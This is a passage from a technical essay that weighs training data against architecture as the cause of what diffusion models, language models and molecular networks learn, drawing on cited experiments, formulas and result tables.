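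Adversarial networks and variational autoencoders (which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild it) did not reproduce each other's outputs well. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such models fail to capture the distribution. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) offers a more convincing explanation. The random numbers that enter an adversarial generator have no fixed meaning. If the generator's first layer rotates them, it still produces the same collection of pictures, but each picture now comes from a different set of numbers. Two such generators could therefore produce the same collection of faces and still turn the same numbers into different faces. A diffusion model doesn't have this freedom, because its noise has the same pixels as the picture and its objective determines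 how each noisy picture should change. The mismatch between adversarial networks is therefore not evidence against the claim that the data determine what a generator learns.

### Different halves of the same faces

Two networks can generate nearly the same image even when they were trained on different photographs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained U-Nets on two non-overlapping subsets of a collection of celebrity faces and gave both networks the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training pictures. With 1,000, they generated training faces with some regions distorted. With 100,000, they generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anyone in either subset. At that size, each network also removed noise equally well from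 its training photographs and from new ones.

Both networks had the same design, so this experiment tests how much the result depends on the choice of training photographs, not on architecture. Two networks with a shared bias could agree on the same wrong answer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the result to the bias. They argue that without strong restrictions, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 photographs could never be enough.

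The researchers also looked for the bias directly. A trained denoiser breaks a noisy picture into patterns, keeps those that stand out from the noise and shrinks the rest. The patterns were waves that run along contours and fill smooth regions, which suit photographs well. The researchers then trained networks on artificial pictures for which other patterns would have been better. The networks mostly found the better patterns but still kept some of the waves. Since nothing in those pictures favored the waves, this is good evidence that the preference comes from the network or its training.

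Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Given the same noise, the four networks generated similar faces, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to what Betker describes, because the transformer lacks a convolutional network's built-in bias toward nearby pixels.

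Some of the similarity may come from the noise. Many samplers inject fresh noise at every step, and *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two models trained on only 500 images each can generate highly similar pictures if they receive the same sequence of injected noise, but that the similarity disappears if the sequences differ. At least with this kind of sampler, matching pictures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that two models have learned the same thing from their data.

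### How much the mean and covariance predict

Wang and colleagues found that a formula with no neural network in it predicts much of what the four networks draw. It uses two statistics of the training set. The mean $\mu$ is the average face, and the covariance $C$ records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The best denoiser that is restricted to a linear formula is

$$D(x) = \mu + C\,(C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x - \mu),$$

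where $I$ is the identity matrix. Running it from a starting noise $x_T$ of standard deviation $\sigma_T$ down to zero noise gives the picture

$$x_0 = \mu + C^{1/2}\,(C + \sigma_T^2 I)^{-1/2}\,(x_T - \mu).$$

The formula splits the noise into independent directions, each a pattern of pixels that tend to change together, such as a whole background getting lighter. It shrinks the noise in each direction to vary as much as real faces do, then adds the result to the average face. If the noise starts with a standard deviation of 80 and faces have a standard deviation of 4 in some direction, the noise in that direction shrinks to a twentieth of its size. In directions where faces hardly vary, the noise almost vanishes.

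Two random halves of a face collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the formula gives nearly the same picture for both. The formula's pictures also resemble those from the U-Nets and transformers. To check that these statistics matter to real networks, Wang and colleagues divided the photographs into two sets that differed in their mean or variance along one direction. Networks trained on these sets produced pictures that were much less alike.

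Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, show why such simple statistics have so much influence. They trained a U-Net on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they tested it on real photographs and on artificial data with the same mean and covariance but no other structure. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from both. After that it did better on the real photographs, so it had begun to use relations among three or more pixels. They also prove that, in a simplified model, learning relations between pairs takes a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, while learning more complex relations can take at least the cube of the number of dimensions.

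The linear formula explains the coarse agreement better than the details. Real networks disagreed much more than the linear theory predicts, and its predictions of which noises would cause the most disagreement correlated at only 0.33 with the measured differences. The formula's resemblance to the trained networks on these tests also weakens the case for data determination, because it uses only relationships between pairs of pixels and clearly lacks the networks' competence. Two networks could produce images that match closely in pose, lighting and background even if only one of them can draw an ear.

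### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain new pictures by two restrictions that convolutional networks have. One is *locality*, which means that the network estimates each pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it. The other is *equivariance*: if the input shifts to the left, the output shifts with it, because the same filters run over the whole picture. They worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. For a pixel $q$ it is

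$$\hat{D}(x)_q = \sum_{p} w_p\; p_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_p \propto \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_{[q]} - p\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big),$$

where $x_{[q]}$ is the square patch of the noisy picture around $q$, and $p$ runs over every patch of that size from anywhere in any training picture. This has the same form as the formula that copies, except that it compares patches where the other compares whole pictures. Each part of the picture ends up close to some training patch, but distant parts can settle on patches from different photographs. The result is a mosaic.

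The smallest example has a training set of two pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. The unrestricted formula can return only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted formula can return any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Broad black and white stripes satisfy this rule. A single black dot on white doesn't, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with picture size, and all but two of them are new.

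Kamb and Ganguli then compared the picture this theory produces from each sample of noise with the one a trained network produces from the same noise. The table gives the median $r^2$, which measures how much of the variation in a network's picture the theory accounts for, with 1 as a perfect match. The figure for the U-Net on faces comes from a version of the theory that has locality but not equivariance, so patches must stay in their original places. ResNets are plain convolutional networks that keep the picture at one size.

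| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.96 | 0.90 (locality only) |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the best network on clothing and CIFAR-10.) These figures are remarkable for a theory that involves no training, though it does need the patch size at each stage, which Kamb and Ganguli measured from the trained network. They found that the patches shrink as the picture takes shape, to under about five pixels in the last stages. This explains why networks trained on clothing sometimes draw trousers with three legs, a well-known defect. The theory predicts the same trousers from the same noise, because whether a leg forms in one part of the picture doesn't depend on how many legs have formed in distant parts.

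The theory is less accurate for a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. Its median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images. The network often drew a coherent object where the theory predicted only a loose mosaic of similar shape.

The U-Net drew more orderly faces than the ResNet, although both are convolutional networks trained on the same photographs. The version of the theory without equivariance described the U-Net's faces better than the full theory did. The ResNet computes each pixel from an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture, so it has no information about the position of a pixel in the middle. The U-Net can use the whole picture, and it does so on faces, where eyes and mouths nearly always sit in the same places.

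### Locality from the data

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that many networks have no such restriction. A U-Net can usually use information from the whole image, and transformers, which have neither locality nor equivariance built in, also generate new images. The paper argues that networks rely on nearby pixels because those are the informative ones in most photographs.

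In the linear denoiser, one row of the matrix $C(C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ gives the influence of every input pixel on one output pixel. This influence depends only on the data and the noise level. For CIFAR-10, whose photographs show varied objects in varied positions, it is concentrated around the output pixel. For centred faces, it spreads to matching features, so that one eye helps to predict the other. Lukoianov and colleagues found roughly the same patterns of influence in trained networks of different architectures. They also altered a training set by amounts too small to see, so that distant pixels became correlated, and the trained network then relied on those pixels. Since only the data had changed, the pattern must have come from the data.

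They then tested how well several formulas predict a trained U-Net's output. The plain linear denoiser beat all the earlier patch-based methods, including Kamb and Ganguli's. The most accurate formula was Kamb and Ganguli's with the square patches replaced by the patterns derived from the covariance. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) later improved the match by giving pixels partial weight, where the earlier formulas had counted each one fully or not at all.

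This settles which parts of an image the networks use, at least for these datasets, but it doesn't explain why they generate new images. The covariance comes from the data, but the best unrestricted denoiser for the same data simply copies the training photographs. The linear denoiser avoids copying only because it is constrained to be linear. If a trained network behaves much like it, something about the network or its training must keep it from using everything else in the dataset. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues soften their position slightly, accepting that architectures influence image quality but maintaining that the main role of an architecture is to capture patterns already in the data.

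The size of the dataset connects the two explanations. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) distinguishes the neighbourhood that a denoiser needs from the largest one it can safely use. The covariance determines the neighbourhood it needs, and the number of examples determines the largest it can safely use. Large patches have so many possible contents that a limited dataset can't cover them, and a model that relies on such patches makes severe errors. For natural images, the two sizes are about the same. A network biased toward small neighbourhoods therefore loses little useful information and avoids the errors that large patches would cause.

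### One thousand faces and five networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reply to both sides with an experiment that holds the data fixed. They trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and gave each the same starting noises. The versions had small differences in their pooling layers, channels and padding. Pooling layers shrink the picture inside the network, so adding more of them lets each output pixel draw on a wider area. Channels are the separate grids of numbers the network computes at each stage. Circular padding treats the left and right edges of the picture as neighbours, which removes the usual clue to a pixel's position.

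| Version of the U-Net | What it drew |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding | Features that ignore their place in the picture |

The statistics of the data can't explain these differences, since every version was trained on the same data. Neighbourhood size can't explain all of them, because it is the same in the standard version, the one with fewer channels and the one with circular padding. Levine and Weiss also trained simple networks in which every layer processes the whole picture. With 1,000 units in the hidden layers, such a network memorised the 1,000 faces. With 500 or 100 units, it generated new but less detailed ones. So originality doesn't require locality, and using a convolutional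 network doesn't rule out copying.

They conclude that a diffusion model works only if the bias of its architecture matches the data, and they prove this for some simple cases. However large the dataset, a linear denoiser can only reproduce the data's mean and covariance, in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a convolutional network with a small field of view can only learn from the distribution of patches of that size.

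Using only 1,000 faces makes the network look more important than it would be with more data, and Levine and Weiss partly concede this by listing the small dataset as a limitation. In Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment, a U-Net trained on 1,000 faces was between copying its training data and generating new faces. Wang and colleagues found mostly copies at 1,000 and new faces from 3,000 upwards, with the threshold depending on the network's capacity and the picture size. Near such a threshold, one more pooling layer can be enough to make a network produce copies instead of new faces. With 100,000 faces, the versions with three and four pooling layers might well generate the same pictures, but nobody in these studies ran that comparison.

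A change to the training objective had effects that fit this account. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the network's error only at randomly chosen pixels, as few as 2% of the picture. This improved the FID from 13.72 to 5.10 with 10,000 celebrity faces, but only from 2.23 to 1.85 with 50,000. On a subset of 100,000 ImageNet pictures the FID fell from 25.99 to 15.58, but on the full collection it fell only from 4.98 to 4.83. Part of the gain with 10,000 faces came from stability, because ordinary training broke down on that set. The same noise still gave broadly similar pictures with and without the change, which mostly affected details such as an unrealistic bulge on a head.

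### What survives of Betker's claim

One of Betker's two examples was that convolutional diffusion models and generators built on vision transformers produce the same images. This is roughly right for small images, common architectures and training sets of tens of thousands of examples. The images that Wang and colleagues compared share broad features even when the models were trained on different halves of a dataset, which is a stronger result than Betker described.

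No one has yet used these methods to test his other example, that models which generate an image piece by piece match diffusion models. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model makes a long series of random choices, so there is no single starting noise to share. A fair test would compare whole collections of output, for instance by counting how often each model draws people with glasses.

The condition that models have enough weights and training complicates Betker's argument. On a fixed dataset, a diffusion model with plenty of both approaches the formula that copies its training images. All architectures flexible enough to reach that formula would agree, as he says, but only in returning the training photographs. Networks produce new pictures only when they stop short of this formula, and two networks produce the same new pictures only if they stop short in similar ways. Betker could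 reply that commercial datasets are too large for any model to get near the copying limit, and Zhang and colleagues' results support him there. But the agreement would then depend partly on a bias that standard networks share, as well as on the dataset.

Betker's view that architecture only affects how much compute a model needs to approximate its data is too strong. It may hold for the number of channels, since a wider network would presumably sharpen the blurred faces, but it fails for a network that processes only small patches of an image. Adding weights without enlarging the patches can't give that network information about the rest of the face. Engineers discard such designs, so Betker would rarely have met them in his work. The gap between U-Nets and transformers at filling in missing parts is a more serious problem for his view, because both are standard designs and their results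 had matched on ordinary pictures from the same training set.

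## Language models: separating the effect of data from the effect of design

Researchers compared diffusion models by giving them the same starting noise, but this doesn't work for language models, which draw their words one at a time. For language models, researchers compare scores, such as how well each model predicts unseen text or how often it answers questions correctly. Data, design and compute all affect these scores, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Research on image classifiers produced a method for separating them.

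### The precedent of CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. It was trained to match each picture with its own text, and it handled unfamiliar pictures unusually well. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of test photographs that researchers collected by repeating the process behind ImageNet's own test set. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, while CLIP scores only about 6 points lower.

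One obvious explanation was that language had taught CLIP something that plain labels don't. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this explanation against four others. More accurate classifiers tend to do better on both sets of photographs, so the researchers needed a measure that removes this effect. They used *effective robustness*,

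$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a curve that predicts an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. Suppose classifiers that score 75% on the old photographs usually score 63% on the new ones. A model that scores 75% and 69% then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on these pictures and texts, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised the CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

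Fang and colleagues then removed the language model altogether. CLIP training on a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr photographs does produce robust models. They took a vision transformer that had learned from those pictures alone, without captions, and trained it further on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and was about as robust. More than a hundred experiments with different prompts ruled out the wording of the class names as the cause. Other methods with objectives similar to CLIP's produced little or no robustness when trained on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had already found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. That left the variety of the pictures as the main cause. Language mattered indirectly, because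 captions let people use pictures that nobody had labelled.

This result concerns the relation between two accuracies, and a model can keep that relation while scoring much lower on both. On the Flickr-captioned ImageNet photographs, the CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 31.5% and the ordinary classifier 48.7%. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes, but architecture wasn't one of them. They relied instead on an earlier finding by CLIP's developers that architecture made no difference to robustness.

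### From training loss to test loss

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same idea to language models. They trained two architectures, each with about 420 million weights. Llama is a transformer, so it can use every earlier token directly. Mamba is a *state-space model*, which updates a running summary of fixed size with each token. The training texts came from three collections: FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages; C4, a broader sample of the web; and The Pile, a mixture of sources, with its copyrighted parts removed. Including published models, the team had more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training.

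For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. As a model trains, both losses fall, and they trace a curve that fits a *shifted power law*,

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}.$$

$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus can approach on general text and on the test questions. The researchers fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ to the checkpoints. If $\kappa$ is 1, halving the gap between a model's loss on general text and $E_{\text{text}}$ also halves the gap between its loss on the test questions and $E_{\text{test}}$. If $\kappa$ is 2, the gap on the test questions shrinks to a quarter.

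The team then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. A different corpus moved them to a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Switching between Llama and Mamba barely moved the curve. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, and the optimizer settings had no visible effect, although runs with one of the two optimizers mostly failed and the team left them out. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference. However, one group of published models was well off the curve for its corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is *weight tying*, a design choice in which a model uses the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, but they didn't test this.

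They also compared individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. MMLU consists of exam questions, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Lower values are better throughout.

| Training corpus | Model | Loss on text from that corpus | MMLU loss | ARC-Easy loss | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
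| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

On MMLU, changing the corpus moved the loss by up to 3.1, while changing the architecture moved it by at most 0.3. This is the strongest evidence for Betker's view that I would expect from models this small.

On ARC-Easy, Llama's loss was 0.46 higher than Mamba's when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is twice the difference between Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu and Llama trained on The Pile. Each row of the table describes a single model, so this may be chance, but the architectures match more closely on average than on individual skills.

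The power law leaves out how much compute it takes to move along the curve. Write $C$ for compute, $A$ for architecture and $D$ for data. Training turns compute into a training loss, and that loss then corresponds to a test loss:

$$L_{\text{test}} = g_D\big(h_{A,D}(C)\big).$$

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the outer function, $g$, depends on the data and hardly at all on the architecture, while the inner function, $h$, depends on both. Two models trained on the same text with the same compute can therefore be on the same curve, but one may be much further along it. In the table, Llama and Mamba reached the same training loss after the same amount of text, but both are modern designs that engineers kept because they train efficiently. The researchers advise choosing data for the skills a model should have and architecture for efficiency, which is close to what Betker says. They leave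 open whether models with matching losses also behave alike.

Comparing language models by their loss on held-out text could mislead when companies train on different data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, argues that developers should compare their models this way, since this one number largely describes the range of OpenAI's models' abilities. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, however, the Mamba models trained on The Pile and on C4 had almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text (3.32 and 3.31) but different losses on MMLU (4.51 and 5.04). Reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses but score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

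### Crossing recipes with corpora

Researchers can divide the credit for progress between data and design by training old designs on new data and new designs on old data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year they took a public text corpus and a published model recipe, which included the architecture, optimizer and settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model from 2025. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered partly by a trained classifier.

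Patel and Han trained combinations of these with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, a small amount by current standards. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss on each model's own corpus, because some text is easier to predict. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

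If the two gains multiply, together they are worth about 44 times as much compute. Data made up about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide a product:

$$\frac{\ln 12.0}{\ln 12.0 + \ln 3.7} = \frac{2.48}{3.79} \approx 0.66.$$

This is a gain of about 51% per year from data and 24% per year from recipes. Patel and Han's headline figure, that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, is 12.0 divided by 3.7.

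They also asked whether new data help only with new recipes. They modelled the score of recipe $m$ on corpus $d$ as

$$s_{m,d} = \mu + a_m + b_d + \text{error},$$

with one contribution from the recipe and another from the corpus. This explained 88% of the variance in scores. The figure doesn't mean that data account for 88% of progress, and it rules out only large interactions. Imagine that the old recipe scores 0 on old data and 8 on new data, while the new recipe scores 3 and 13. Better data add 8 points with the old recipe and 10 with the new one, yet an additive model explains 99% of the variance. In the real experiment, the unexplained 12% mixes any such interaction with noise in the benchmarks.

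Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, since in big networks the signals used for training can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. An experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOPs cannot measure the benefit of solving problems that appear only in much larger runs. Better data may also matter less for large models. Junk in the training text does more harm to a small network, which has little room, than to a large one, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times, which works worse than training on a bigger and messier collection.

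The experiment has two other limits. Every recipe uses a transformer, so the experiment can't measure what the transformer contributed. The "data" side also includes a lot of human design. For example, people chose to use a classifier to select text that improves models, and such a filter may favour text that resembles the benchmarks. As with the cleaning of the anime faces, the improvement could be credited to the data or to the procedure used to select it.

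### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute much more of the progress to architecture. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7.

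Small experiments miss gains that increase with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes such methods as *scale-dependent*: they help little, or even hurt, in small training runs and help more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted the rest with a power law, $a\,C^{-\alpha}$. If the fitted numbers are $a_L$ and $\alpha_L$ for the LSTM and $a_T$ and $\alpha_T$ for the transformer, then an LSTM trained with compute $C$ performs like a transformer trained with $C/f(C)$, where

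$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a_L}{a_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_T} C^{\,1-\alpha_L/\alpha_T}.$$

The transformer's advantage is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with scale if the transformer's exponent is larger. For example, if $\alpha_L$ were four fifths of $\alpha_T$, 100,000 times more compute would make the advantage ten times bigger.

The LSTM and the transformer had different exponents. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. By contrast, a modern transformer and one with several components returned to their early forms had nearly the same exponent. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, their figure for 2023, which they took from the trend among notable models, not from the top model of each year.

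| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Advice from 2020 gave too much to model size, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended increasing both equally. The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This figure is unrelated to Patel and Han's 88%, which measures how well an additive model fits their scores.

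The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the networks tested, none of which had more than 29 million weights, so a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built a public platform for testing new architectures, also expect gains to vary with compute. They treat a design as an improvement only after comparing it on identical data at five budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

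Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Their total falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Fogelson, a co-author, has since said in an online discussion that they do not claim better datasets explain the difference.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Patel and Han began in 2019, when the transformer was already in use, and Gundlach and colleagues agree that later design changes brought modest gains at small scale. The studies also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one kind of text, which can't show whether a corpus makes a model better at exam questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves show that changing the corpus can have this effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for both possibilities, that most of the progress came from data quality and that much of the measured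 efficiency gain came from a few scale-dependent changes.

Betker could accept all of this, since he regards architecture as a means of using compute efficiently. But his claim requires "enough" training, and that condition becomes very hard to meet when the gap keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would only match a transformer trained with about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$. Their fit also assumes that both architectures approach the same minimum loss, so it can't show that an LSTM would eventually catch up.

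### Learning from examples in the prompt

Architecture can also affect which abilities a model acquires. Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated where this ability, called *in-context learning*, comes from. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth, whose label the network had to predict.

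Every character kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, which the researchers call *bursty*, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. A network could label it correctly either by remembering the label from earlier training or by copying it from the sequence. Both methods give the same answer, so the training data don't determine which one a network should learn. To find out which it had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each. Remembered labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

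A transformer's in-context learning depended on its training data. It became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose, as the number of different characters grew from 100 to 1,600, when a character could have several labels, and when a character's examples varied more. Most of these changes made the network worse at remembering labels. It learned in context and remembered labels well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions that words have in natural languages. Text has all these properties. It is bursty, for example, because a rare name tends to appear several times in one article and then not again for a long time.

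Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network of the same depth, width and number of weights. They trained these networks on the same sequences and searched widely for good settings. The transformer had learned in context from this data, but none of the recurrent networks ever did better than guessing on the new characters.

This result challenges data determination more directly than a difference in efficiency would, but it has limits. The networks were small, and the recurrent ones were also worse at remembering labels, so they may have been weak learners on this task. Earlier researchers had taught recurrent networks to learn from examples by designing the training for that purpose, so recurrence doesn't make the ability impossible. The result also may not extend to newer designs such as Mamba. Training the recurrent networks for longer might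 not help, since even the transformers tended to lose some of their in-context learning as training went on.

### Matched losses, different habits

Since equal losses don't guarantee equal behaviour, some researchers have compared the behaviour of published models directly. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) studied how models get stuck repeating themselves. Each run starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token, given only the last two tokens. The measure is the share of 96 starts that end in one token repeating forever.

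All the models in the main comparison were trained on The Pile. Among those with 125 to 170 million weights, the share was 43% for Pythia, 5% for GPT-Neo, and zero for Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent design. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, so the difference between them doesn't follow the usual division between architectures. That difference persisted in larger versions of both. Most of these Pythia and GPT-Neo models tended to arrive at the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models stayed there.

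The finding shows that models of similar size trained on the same corpus can still behave differently. It doesn't identify the cause, because the models also differ in their optimizers, tokenizers and the order of their training data. The behavior tested here is also narrow. Nine tokens of preceding text can change the result completely, and nobody has established how the behavior relates to repetition in ordinary use.

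Even a controlled experiment can mistake an accident of the starting weights for an effect of design. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report on an automated research system that trained small models on at most 10 million words. In one experiment, it compared two architectures on two versions of the data and calculated the interaction,

$$I = (s_{A_2,D_2} - s_{A_2,D_1}) - (s_{A_1,D_2} - s_{A_1,D_1}),$$

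which is zero if the change of data has the same effect on both architectures. The first result was −0.69, as if the value of the data depended on the design. Both architectures had used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so their common parts should have started with identical weights. But 53 of the 140 blocks of weights they shared were different. After the system copied the starting weights across, the interaction was +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

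This was one experiment on small models, so data and architecture may still interact. But it does mean that a difference between two single runs is weak evidence, and the gap Mayilvahanan and colleagues found on ARC-Easy is such a difference. Chan and colleagues' result is harder to explain away this way, because every recurrent network in a broad search failed while transformers trained on the same sequences succeeded.

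## Scientific and small-data problems: general methods against specialised designs

Text and photographs are plentiful, so a general network can learn from them much of what a designer might have built in. Data about molecules are scarcer. Jumper, Evans and colleagues noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that determining one protein's structure takes months to years, and that laboratories had determined about 100,000 unique structures. Molecules also obey exact physical rules, while nobody has such rules for English or for how objects look in photographs. Domain-specific design should therefore be more likely to help with molecules than with text or photographs.

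### What a built-in symmetry saves

A molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces. If two atoms are one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart, with the first at the origin and the second at (1, 0, 0), a quarter turn can move the second to (0, 1, 0). A network given the coordinates receives two different inputs and has to learn from examples that they have the same energy. If the network is given only the distance between the atoms, its input is 1 in both cases, so one example covers every orientation.

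Forces have a direction, which should turn with the molecule. For any rotation $R$ and atom positions $x$,

$$E(Rx) = E(x), \qquad F(Rx) = R\,F(x).$$

An output that obeys the first rule is *invariant*, and one that obeys the second is *equivariant*. The second rule follows from the first if the network computes forces as the downhill slope of the energy, $F = -\nabla E$. Equivariant networks guarantee such rules in every layer, often by tracking arrows and other geometric objects that rotate in a known way.

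The alternative is *data augmentation*, which means training on transformed copies of each example. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies each symmetry would take. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, so covering its possible positions takes about

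$$\frac{4\pi\,(4)^2}{(0.1)^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

copies.

| Change that leaves the energy the same | Copies needed per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion, which gives the mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift within a repeating box 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about $10^{32}$ |

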